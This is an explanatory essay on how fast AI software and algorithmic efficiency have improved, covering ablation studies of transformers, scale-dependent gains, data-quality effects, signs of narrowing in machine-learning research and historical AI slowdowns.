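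Tuning to benchmarks also makes progress look faster than it is. Developers can train a model on the kinds of questions in a benchmark, and published questions leak into later training data. The newest models have had the most opportunity for both, so this could hide a slowdown in general ability. Ho thinks this tuning should lower the estimates only a little, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

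Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. The 2024 study excludes it, and the later ones capture only part of it, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. Ho found only one published rate of improvement for post-training, an informal figure of threefold a year that Anthropic gave without explanation. Since o1, companies have put much more effort into this stage. A measure of pretraining alone could therefore show progress slowing when researchers had moved to more productive work.

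### The rate since 2023

No published study estimates how the rate of software progress changed from year to year between 2024 and 2026. For catch-up progress, the closest evidence comes from Scher, who repeated his analysis using only models released since July 2024. He found a median of about 17-fold a year and a weighted average of about 70-fold, slightly above his results for the whole period. These estimates show no sign of a slowdown, but the short window leaves very few models at each capability level.

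Amodei has said that the rate of algorithmic progress rose from about 1.68-fold a year in 2020 to perhaps fourfold by 2025. The first number matches Hernandez and Brown's result for image recognition, while the second is his guess about language models and includes hardware efficiency, so the two numbers don't show that a single rate increased. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also suggests there may be double-counting. When a company buys more chips, its software may at first use them less efficiently. Restoring the old efficiency is valuable work, but anyone who counts all the new chips as extra compute has already included the gain from it.

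A controlled record would avoid several of these problems. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines a public contest, open since 2024, to match the performance of a small GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible on eight chips of a fixed type. The organisers keep the design and training time of every record-setting entry, so nobody has to guess at undisclosed compute. But a contest at this scale can't show the benefit of methods that help only in large models, and some of its gains have little to do with learning. One entrant cut the time by about 9% just by updating a standard software library.

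Capability scores suggest that AI progress has accelerated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the best models' scores rose by 0.352 a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 a year afterwards. Its method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so this result alone is weak evidence. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

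Faster growth in capability implies faster software progress only if extra training compute wasn't responsible. Epoch AI's dashboard gives a single growth rate for frontier training compute since 2020, and Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before his post without much growth in training compute. If compute grew fivefold a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, the two slopes would correspond to software progress of about 1.6-fold a year before the break and 12-fold after it. The exact figures are very uncertain, but with steady fivefold compute growth and a constant k, any plausible value of k gives a large increase. This is consistent with METR's finding that faster growth in compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Part of the apparent jump must still come from letting reasoning models think for longer when people use them, which the calculation wrongly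 attributes to better training.

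## How much of the improvement came from a few large advances

The same yearly rate of software progress could come from dozens of small refinements, from one old advance that helps more as training runs grow, or from better training text. A long gap between fundamental advances is more worrying if a few of them produced most of the past improvement. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by recreating old methods and comparing models trained with them to models trained with newer ones.

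### Taking a modern transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started with ablations, experiments in which researchers replace one part of a system with an older version and measure how much worse the system performs. They tested a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by modern standards, and calculated how much more compute it needed after each replacement to reach the same prediction error.

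Most of the individual changes had small effects. A newer way of encoding word order made training 44% more efficient, and a newer activation function, the curve each unit applies to its input, made it 17% more efficient. Different schedules for shrinking the size of the training steps changed the result by less than 5%. The largest architectural effect, 87%, came from normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range and works better before each layer's main computation than after it.

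Researchers usually multiply the gains from individual changes, but here that overstated the combined gain. Multiplied together, the gains from four of the changes were equivalent to 3.55 times the compute, but when the team reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33 times. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the individual gains multiply to 21.7 times, while the measured gain was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits, and anyone testing it that way would blame the engine for the mismatch.

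They also noticed that papers proposing a method tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do. Multiplying the published gains from a long list of advances therefore overstates the total improvement.

The team then included other researchers' estimates of a threefold gain from better datasets, a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, and a 1.6-fold gain from better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. That brought the total gain for small models to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

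### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues think scale explains most of the shortfall. They write the compute-equivalent gain as f(C), meaning that a model trained with the old method on compute C performs as well as one trained with the new method on C / f(C). If f(C) is the same at every C, the advance is scale-independent, and one experiment at any size is enough to measure the gain. If f(C) changes with C, the advance is scale-dependent, and the gain depends on how much compute the developer has.

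To look for this, they trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters on the same web text, tuning the size of the training steps separately for each architecture. They then fitted the usual scaling law, error = E + a / Cᵇ, where C is compute and E, set at 1.9, is the error that more compute can't remove. The exponent b was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer built much like the 2017 original, and 0.093 for a modern one. At these values, ten times the compute cuts the error above E by about 14% for the LSTM and about 19% for the modern transformer.

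Because of that difference, an LSTM needs more compute to match a modern transformer, and the gap widens with scale. Setting the two curves equal shows that the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39 (0.093 / 0.067 − 1). Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies that ratio by about 2.4.

The old and new transformers, by contrast, have nearly the same exponent. The refinements between them somewhat reduced the compute needed for training but hardly changed how well the architecture scales. Of the network changes the team tested, only the move from the LSTM to the transformer is clearly a fundamental advance in that sense.

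The benefit of the Chinchilla correction also depends on scale, even though the correction didn't change the network's architecture. The team calculated from published scaling laws that training with the old proportions of parameters to text takes almost no extra compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 times as much compute at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7 times as much at 10²³. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this is partly why the mistake lasted until 2022. It did little harm until training runs became huge, and finding it took a series of very expensive runs.

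### Rebuilding eleven years of progress

Gundlach and colleagues used these curves to estimate the total gain at the 2023 compute frontier, which they put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The factors multiply, so the shares below are of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
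| Everything else they counted | about 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Commentators still quote a total of 6,930-fold, which comes from an earlier version of the paper. The current total is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year. The 22,000-fold improvement that the team set out to explain is 6.5 times the current total. Better data, better tokenisers and many small unlisted innovations could explain the difference, as could an error in the exponents.

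A developer with little compute would have seen much less progress. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the team estimates that better algorithms gave perhaps a 20-fold gain over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give. Overall, rare changes of architecture interrupted long periods of refinement. A smooth exponential curve fitted to this history makes the advances look much steadier than they were.

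### One series of models, two rates of progress

Scale dependence also makes it hard to speak of a single rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last and all using the same method. Measured against LSTMs, the gain from better algorithms grows by about 63% a year. Measured against dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, it stays at twofold and the yearly growth is zero. Starting from an arbitrary gain of 1,000 over the LSTM, the series would look like this:

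| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000× | 2× |
| 2 | 1,630× | 2× |
| 3 | 2,657× | 2× |
| 4 | 4,331× | 2× |

Nobody in this example invents anything after the first year. The gain over the LSTM still rises because each new budget is larger, and the LSTM falls further behind at larger budgets. A forecaster who saw only the gain column might wrongly expect rapid algorithmic progress to continue even if compute stayed fixed.

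The figure of zero assumes that mixture-of-experts gives a twofold saving at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later scaling studies in which the saving grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. The estimates differ widely, but if either is right, the transformer era produced at least one architectural advance whose benefit grows with scale. That would weaken the case that nothing since 2017 counts as fundamental.

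How much this problem distorted the 22,000-fold estimate is also disputed. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that the data include many models from after 2018, trained at different times and with different budgets. If later models did no better than earlier ones of the same size, the statistical fit should have shown no progress. But budgets and release dates rose together so closely that the fit does not separate their effects well.

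The choice of comparison may also explain why *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development* attributes a growing share of frontier performance to scaling (from 77% to 88%). Recent language models are nearly all transformers, so a comparison among them would attribute to compute any advantage that the transformer gains over the LSTM as models get larger.

### Five orders of magnitude

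The LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the reconstruction extends their curve to more than 100,000 times as much compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating" and notes that the dependence on scale might differ at larger scales. The project had little computing power, and its final experiments took three days on eight chips.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total of 3,360 depends on the gap between the exponents by making the gap 25% larger and smaller. When they kept the curves matched to the error they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent, which also made the curves fit their measurements poorly, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. In every case, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together accounted for most of the gain, so the finding that progress was concentrated in a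 few changes is much more secure than the total itself.

The comparison could be unfair to either architecture. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did. But the training passages were only 128 tokens long, which gave the transformer little chance to benefit from its better memory for distant text. Counting only FLOP also leaves out the transformer's advantage of training in parallel.

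More broadly, Ho questions whether the total improvement is as large as he estimates. His best guess is that software progress is tenfold a year, which implies a roughly millionfold difference in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. Yet the two models' algorithms don't look that different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent advances help explain the discrepancy, but he is "not yet totally convinced that the numbers add up." The reconstruction gives about twofold progress a year, which leaves most of his tenfold estimate unexplained.

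Some of the difference must come from what the reconstruction leaves out. It stops in 2023, before reasoning models. It also measures success by prediction error, so it would miss the gains from human feedback and reinforcement learning even if it extended to 2026.

### Better models or better data

Prediction error is also a poor measure of improvements in training data. A dataset full of worked explanations can make a model much better at answering questions without helping it predict a fixed sample of ordinary web pages. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He describes the architecture and training setup of Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, as practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, and he credits this almost entirely to a larger dataset aimed more closely at the tasks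 in the tests.

Millidge proposed settling the question by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. An experiment published in September 2026 did almost that, and Gundlach and colleagues cite it as a sign that newer datasets could matter more than the factor of three they had allowed for. The experimenters chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model, and the datasets from a collection of web pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to choose text that improves a model. The experimenters trained combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

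At 10¹⁹ FLOP, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and improvements in model recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. That is about 51% a year from data and 24% a year from models.

Improvements in recipes and datasets looked largely independent, since adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Their separate compute savings of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, but moving from the oldest recipe and dataset to the newest of both saved only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. In the ablations too, improvements measured separately implied a larger total gain than combining them gave.

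The experimenters warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible. As models grow, the signals that adjust the parameters can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, chips can run out of memory, and training can become impractically slow. Much of the work on normalisation, attention and mixture-of-experts went into solving these problems. A change that keeps a run from collapsing at 10²⁵ FLOP shows no measurable benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP if runs of that size don't collapse anyway, so the figure of 3.7 probably understates what model research achieved.

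The figure for data may be too high for large models. Much of the improvement came from filtering, which helps small models most because they have limited capacity. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. They trained models of various sizes on each version, repeating the text many times. Small models did better with filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with the unfiltered sample, and large enough models even learned something from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order.

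Companies still have reason to filter their training data. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of their 240-trillion-token archive unfiltered would start to outperform filtering at around 10³⁰ FLOP. Forethought puts today's largest training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of that. The advantage of filtering probably shrinks as compute increases toward 10³⁰ FLOP, but no one has measured by how much at the frontier.

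The result also depends on the choice of test. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources including scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored worse in the September experiment than the older Reddit collection. The experimenters suspect that little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The datasets could well have ranked differently on programming tests.

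A better dataset is not a fundamental advance, which matters to the argument that a slowdown in such advances would delay practical progress. If even half of the measured gain from better data holds at scale, a large part of the improvement in pretraining since 2019 came from careful work on data that required no new learning method for neural networks.

### Core algorithms since 2018

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from public information in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. He allows threefold for mixture-of-experts, at most 1.5-fold for the other changes that Gundlach's team examined, and twofold for everything they missed, which together make at most a ninefold improvement.

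He keeps engineering separate because its gains are limited. A company can make better use of its chips, but it can't use more than 100% of their speed. A commenter on the essay collected figures from some well-documented training projects, which reached 30% of theoretical speed on a single chip in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in later runs on thousands of chips. Engineers worked hard to keep large clusters efficient, but that work looks like no progress from outside.

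As a check, Byrnes uses the roughly 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI trained the original on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. The small modern model nanochat takes three hours on eight newer chips and costs $73. Apart from cheaper hardware, he estimates an 8-fold gain from data, 5-fold from learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from engineering. Together these make a 100-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Learning algorithms alone give a gain of about 26% a year, and data about 35%.

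These figures are close to the September experiment's 24% a year for model recipes, and both methods attribute a larger share to data. The agreement is at best mildly reassuring, because Byrnes chose his factors to show that an account like his could fit the total, and he relied on Gundlach and colleagues for much of that account. GPT-2 is also small by today's standards, so matching it would show little of the benefit from any advance that helps larger models more.

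The strongest objection in the comments was that the ablations left out too many techniques. One commenter listed more than a dozen that Gundlach's team hadn't tested, all used in recent models from DeepSeek and its Chinese competitor Moonshot, and credited one of them, a newer optimiser called Muon, with a twofold gain alone. A member of the team replied that the paper covers only the period up to mid-2023, which excludes Muon and several of the others. Byrnes raised his estimate from between three and five to under ten after such criticism, and someone with access to unpublished methods might raise it again.

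The same exchange shows how hard it is to separate the effects of algorithms and data without inside knowledge. Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two families of public models from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter attributed this to an algorithmic advantage that DeepMind's paper did not explain. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books as the public models' data. Nobody in the discussion could rule out either explanation.

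Byrnes also leaves out some advances because he can't express them as savings in compute. These include techniques that let models handle long documents, which he thinks are very important, as well as human feedback and reasoning training. Another commenter objected that reasoning training does save compute, since a small model that has it can match a larger one that doesn't. Ho and Berg use the same reasoning to estimate a gain of about tenfold for the first reasoning models. Multiplying that by Byrnes's ninefold estimate would give a 90-fold improvement since 2018, or about 75% a year, though the ablations are a good reason to distrust multiplying gains this way. Either way, much of the gain would have come after 2023, when the reconstruction by Gundlach's team ends.

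Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because it works badly on models that can't already solve any of the problems. Forethought thinks the value of reinforcement learning probably keeps growing with scale but knows of no study that measures f(C) for it. Such a study would be difficult because the result also depends on how the model was pretrained.

### Slow progress and slowing progress

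This evidence gives some support to the first premise of the argument for delay, that fundamental advances have become rarer. Core algorithms appear to have improved by only 24% to 30% a year since about 2018, far less than most estimates for software as a whole. Only a few changes substantially altered how well language models scale, and the largest is nine years old.

But a slow rate since 2018 is evidence of a slowdown only if the earlier rate was higher, and for most of the earlier period it probably wasn't. Gundlach and colleagues used a type of LSTM that researchers could have built in 2012, partly because most later variations had brought little benefit. By their account, language modelling went through about five years of minor refinement, then one very large advance, then more refinement. Measured the same way, the years before 2017 would have looked like stagnation.

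A scale-dependent advance can also go unrecognised for years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern transformer beats an LSTM by less than tenfold, so a researcher with a small budget might mistake a new architecture with a similar lead for just another refinement. The next such advance may already be published but not yet tested at a scale where it stands out. Failures are just as hard to spot early. Epoch AI's Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small models but disappoint in large ones. Any count of fundamental advances since 2023 is therefore provisional.

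Total software progress has not visibly slowed. Much of it has come from better data and reinforcement learning, but some of these gains can happen only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of one-time gains that researchers have already made, which are removing duplicate pages from web text and correcting the balance between model size and training data (the Chinchilla correction).

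Scale dependence is more damaging to the argument's second premise, that practical progress needs a steady supply of fundamental advances. The transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM kept growing for years after its invention, without another breakthrough. But developers got these gains by training with more and more compute, so slower compute growth would reduce them.

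## Whether machine-learning research has narrowed

Estimates of efficiency cover only past advances, so evidence about the next one has to come from what researchers are working on now. If new architectures come from ideas outside the current approach, a field in which almost everyone studies transformers may be running short of such ideas. That would support the first premise of the argument for delay even while measured progress stayed fast.

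### More attention to fewer topics

Lu and colleagues present the most detailed evidence of narrowing. From the abstract of each of their 7.2 million papers, which date from 1990 to 2025, they extracted ten keywords, favouring words that are common in that abstract but rare in others. They then used the Gini coefficient, a measure better known from income statistics, to see how unevenly each year's papers covered the keywords. Sort the n keywords from rarest to most common, and let xᵢ be the number of papers that feature the i-th one:

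G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × sum of all x) − (n + 1) / n

The Gini coefficient for keywords is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a single keyword dominates. It stayed at about 0.26 through the rise of the web and the deep-learning boom of 2012, then began climbing in 2017 and reached 0.33 within eight years. Four keywords that appear in 4, 8, 12 and 16 papers would show a similar increase, from 0.25 to 0.325, if they shifted to 2, 8, 12 and 18 papers. Citations also became more concentrated, and their Gini coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

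Both measures describe computer science as a whole, where AI's share of papers grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. That growth alone would make the discipline look narrower, even if work within AI stayed as varied as before. An increase from 40% to 55% raises the chance that two randomly chosen papers are both about AI from 16% to 30%.

Researchers have also moved into AI from other areas. Lu and colleagues labelled each author's work in each year as AI, systems or theory, and found that 53.8% of 918,862 changes of label ended in AI. The share would be 50% if every move were either into or out of AI and the two flows were equal. At most 46.2% of moves were out of AI, so AI gained at least about 70,000 more moves than it lost over the 36 years. The AI label is broad and includes work on fuzzy logic and QR codes. Lu and colleagues describe the typical newcomer as mid-career, but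 the probability of moving into AI peaks 31.8 years after a researcher's first publication.

Reviewers' average self-reported confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale of 0 to 5 in 73,089 reviews of conference submissions from 2017 to 2025. Lu and colleagues suggest that conferences now rely on more inexperienced reviewers, and that reviewers more often receive papers whose AI methods they don't know well. But the mix of conferences also changed, since essentially all the data from before 2021 come from one machine-learning conference, ICLR, and most of the others enter in 2023 or 2024. They rescaled the scores for each conference, which removes only part of this problem. Low confidence might lead reviewers to prefer familiar ideas, but it doesn't show that they are rejecting unusual ones.

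### A decline that began earlier

A second study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a steadier trend using the full text of about 440,000 computer-science papers from 2015 to 2025. The researchers represented each paper by its scientific terms and how often each one appeared. They then calculated the distance between pairs of papers, which is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share none. They measured topic diversity as the average distance across 100,000 random pairs a year.

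In computer science this average distance fell almost in a straight line, by 0.016 over the decade, while in physics and mathematics it barely changed. The fall is small in absolute terms, since two random papers are still about 0.98 apart. It began before 2022 and slowed slightly afterward, from 0.0019 a year to 0.0011, so language models did not start the decline and have not visibly accelerated it. Bekkerman and colleagues also tested each year from 2017 to 2021 for a change in slope and found no significant one.

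Both studies find that computer science has become less varied, but they differ on when the change began. Lu and colleagues see a sharp break in 2017. Bekkerman and colleagues see none, but they can't rule one out, because their data begin only two years before the transformer was introduced, which leaves almost no earlier trend for comparison.

The most common terms show where computer-science papers have converged. "Large language models" was not among the 1,000 most common terms in 2015 and ranked 21st in 2025, while "image processing" fell from 133rd to 491st. But the name of a leading machine-learning conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, also rose from 107th to 15th, and conference names appear mostly in reference lists. Bekkerman and colleagues traced most of an apparent convergence among biomedical papers after 2022 to standard text about licences and disclosures. They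 removed 105 such phrases from the biomedical papers but did not filter the computer-science papers. The share of computer-science papers that follow one seven-section layout grew from 1% to 19%, so part of their convergence may also be a matter of format.

Neither study shows that research within machine learning has become less varied. *Citations Are Late* provides a rough comparison from language processing, where the transformer's share of papers in 2022 was only slightly higher than recurrent networks' share in 2016. By that measure, the field replaced one dominant architecture with another and became hardly more concentrated.

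### The birth and death of ideas

Lu and colleagues' more ambitious claim is that each breakthrough uses up its ideas faster than the last. They treat nouns as ideas and count an idea as dead after three consecutive years out of regular use, though it can come back later. The share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and declined each time.

Lu and colleagues modelled the total number of living ideas with a curve that ecologists use for animal populations, in which growth is fast at first and slows as the population approaches a ceiling, the carrying capacity. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling for ideas, but the number of living ideas later fell below it. The shortfall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. Since 2022 the trend appears to have started bending downwards before the number reached the new ceiling. To explain this, Lu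 and colleagues suppose that breakthroughs recombine existing ideas, and that a very successful approach drives out the alternatives its successor would have come from.

They caution that the period since 2022 is "too thin for a definitive claim" and that the finding about large language models needs more years of data. The earlier part of the pattern is also fragile. They fitted separate curves to the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017 and after 2017, and each curve has six adjustable constants. The middle period has only six yearly observations, so its curve could fit almost any set of numbers well. The end of the series is also uncertain because a new word counts only if it stays in use for a second year, and the data were collected in December 2025, too early to tell which of that year's new words lasted into 2026.

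Their results for AI itself are more encouraging than the headline claim. After each breakthrough, AI gained more new ideas and lost fewer old ones than the rest of computer science, and its lead in new ideas widened. In the other areas, the emergence of new ideas fell below its pre-2012 level. The evidence for exhaustion is clearer outside AI than within it, but this could still matter for AI if its next major method comes from a neighbouring field, as some earlier ones did.

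Lu and colleagues found similar cycles in structural biology, which studies the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. New ideas peaked with cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, and again after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold led to fewer new ideas than cryo-electron microscopy had, but it revived many that had almost disappeared, because researchers could now study structures they previously couldn't. A decline in living ideas is evidently not always permanent, since a breakthrough can revive old lines of research as well as end them.

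### When ideas get harder to find

Economists have a longer record of research becoming less productive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Productivity here means the percentage growth each researcher contributes, so it falls whenever a field needs more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The best-known case is computer chips, whose transistor density doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. By the time of the study, each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

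*Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) quotes figures indicating that research productivity across the whole economy halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double over the same period to keep growth steady. Other researchers dispute the decline. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists their objections, including that the measurements are flawed and that ideas may be getting cheaper to produce.

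Computer science has been adding people much faster than that. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people writing computer-science papers on arXiv, the main site for sharing papers before formal publication, grew from about 156,000 in 2021 to 309,000 in 2025. If research effort in machine learning also doubled while software progress continued at the same yearly rate, research productivity halved in four years.

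This would not mean that progress had slowed. Chip researchers became less productive by about 6.8% a year, but chips still improved on schedule because companies kept hiring. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the rapid hiring may itself explain the fall in productivity, since more people use up the available ideas sooner. Progress could slow once the workforce stops growing. If software progress is threefold a year and productivity keeps halving every four years, a constant number of researchers would achieve only about 1.7-fold a year after four years. That is probably too pessimistic, because a constant workforce would use up ideas more slowly than a growing one, but it shows how a field can depend on a growing workforce without anyone noticing.

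Author counts also exaggerate the growth in effort. When each paper is divided equally among its authors, those new to arXiv's computer-science section since 2021 averaged about a third as many papers in 2025 as those active there in both 2021 and 2025. Roughly three-quarters of newcomers between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so many were experienced researchers using the site for the first time. Few newcomers or established authors have the computing power to test an idea at the scale of a leading model.

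Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, include computing power as an input to research, alongside people:

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A is their joint productivity. The exponents come from the shares of spending that research organisations put into equipment and staff. If the exponent on computing power is 0.2, doubling computing power every two years doubles research output every ten years. The number of AI papers and patents did double about every ten years over the long run, while an index of results on machine-learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years.

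Douglas and Verstyuk assumed no trend in research productivity (A) and still matched the long-run record fairly well, which suggests that AI research has not become steadily less productive. This doesn't contradict the economists, who ask how many people it takes to sustain a percentage growth rate, because the model relates inputs to the amount of output. More relevant here, in the last decade of their data, papers mostly fell short of the model's predictions while benchmark performance tended to exceed them, so the number of papers was a poor guide to how fast AI systems were improving.

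### Gains that disappeared under fair comparison

Some papers report progress that did not happen. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. The researchers could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. When properly tuned, simple older methods, such as recommending what similar customers had liked, often beat six of those seven. The seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

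A year later, *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, by Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, found the same problem in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart. Papers from the previous four years often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods a decade old. Many had used a newer and stronger network than the older methods had, or had tuned their own method on the test data. When Musgrave and his co-authors compared the methods under equal conditions, they found that the improvement was marginal at best.

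Researchers have since found similar cases, including in work on language models. In 2021, Narang and colleagues at Google re-implemented many proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve it. In 2025, Wen, Hall and colleagues compared optimisers, the procedures that decide how far to move each parameter in training, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Inventors of new optimisers had claimed that theirs made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. When the standard optimiser was tuned as carefully as the alternatives, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast on models with 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. The optimisers tested included Muon, which a commenter on Byrnes's essay had credited with a twofold gain.

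These studies are good evidence that the literature overstates progress. But nobody has shown that inflated claims were rarer before 2017, so the studies do little to establish a slowdown. They also concern refinements to existing methods, whereas the advantages of the transformer and of reasoning models have held up in many independent laboratories.

### From narrower papers to fewer advances

Even if machine-learning research has narrowed, it may not produce fewer advances. Keywords identify a paper's subject, but papers on the same subject can take very different approaches. For example, two papers about language models may propose unrelated ways to train them. A count of new words would also have barely reflected the development of reasoning models, because they were made largely from existing methods.

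Papers also cover less of the important work than they once did. OpenAI released o1 without publishing its training method in detail, and no paper gave a full account of how to build such a model until DeepSeek described its own version several months later. Anyone who judges the field from its papers mostly sees work from universities and the more open companies. The unpublished research could be more or less varied than the published work.

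Researchers have practical reasons to converge. If most of them use the same architecture, a faster program for computing attention helps them all, and chip designers know what to design for. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, and that it may be normal once a field has found an approach that works, but they are concerned with what the approach leaves behind. A field can fully exploit its current methods and still keep enough variety to produce a successor, and they think whether it does depends on its institutions. For example, a minority of researchers kept working on neural networks for decades after most of the field had given up on them.

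Lu and colleagues worry that requiring people who submit more papers to review more papers, as several large conferences now do, will narrow research further. In a simulation of 100 scientists, this rule gave the most prolific authors more influence, and the accepted papers clustered around those authors' tastes. Lu and colleagues offer the simulation only as an illustration of how the effect could arise. Li and colleagues are more favourable to such rules because most of the growth in papers comes from new authors, who could also become reviewers.

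The history of neural networks also suggests that a small minority of researchers can be enough, and in a growing field a topic's share can shrink without fewer people working on it. If the number of researchers doubles while an unfashionable topic's share falls by a third, a third more people work on it than before. However, Lu and colleagues find that the total number of living ideas also seems to be starting to fall, not just the less popular ideas' share of attention, though they have fewer years of data for this than for their other findings.

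Software progress has not visibly slowed since 2017, when their measure of concentration began to rise. This doesn't refute them, because their prediction is about finding the transformer's successor, not improving the transformer. They also believe that the field almost certainly contains the beginnings of the next breakthrough already, but that neither citation patterns nor reviewers can reliably identify them. If so, the field has enough ideas but too few people willing to develop unpopular ones, and too little computing power to test them at a scale where their advantage would show.

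## Earlier predictions of a slowdown and what followed

People have argued versions of the claim that a research slowdown will delay practical AI for about as long as neural networks have existed, and many of their predictions are now old enough to check. In recent cases, they were usually right that something was slowing but wrong that AI as a whole would slow with it. In the 1970s and 1980s, however, research and practical use did stall together.

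### The AI winters

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that networks with only input and output layers, like the perceptron, could perform only very basic functions. Networks with extra layers could in theory do much more, but nobody knew how to train them. James Somers, in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), blames the proof for driving almost everyone away from neural networks. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), instead blame slow computers, pointing out that Minsky and Papert had themselves noted that longer chains of units might get around the problem.

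Removing one of these obstacles wasn't enough. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues showed that backpropagation could train deeper networks. Decades of progress had made hardware roughly 50,000 times faster by 2009, but researchers still found such networks too slow for large-scale applications. Graphics chips then sped them up by 5 to 15 times at first, and by more than 35 times in 2012, the year of AlexNet. The delay from the proof to a network that beat its rivals lasted 43 years.

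The rest of AI relied mostly on hand-written rules. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI was too brittle and narrow to be of practical use, and funding fell. AI boomed again in the 1980s with expert systems, which applied thousands of if-then rules that engineers had collected by interviewing specialists. They did some narrow jobs well, such as configuring computer orders, but the rules were expensive to maintain and failed on cases nobody had foreseen. The market for the special computers that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987.

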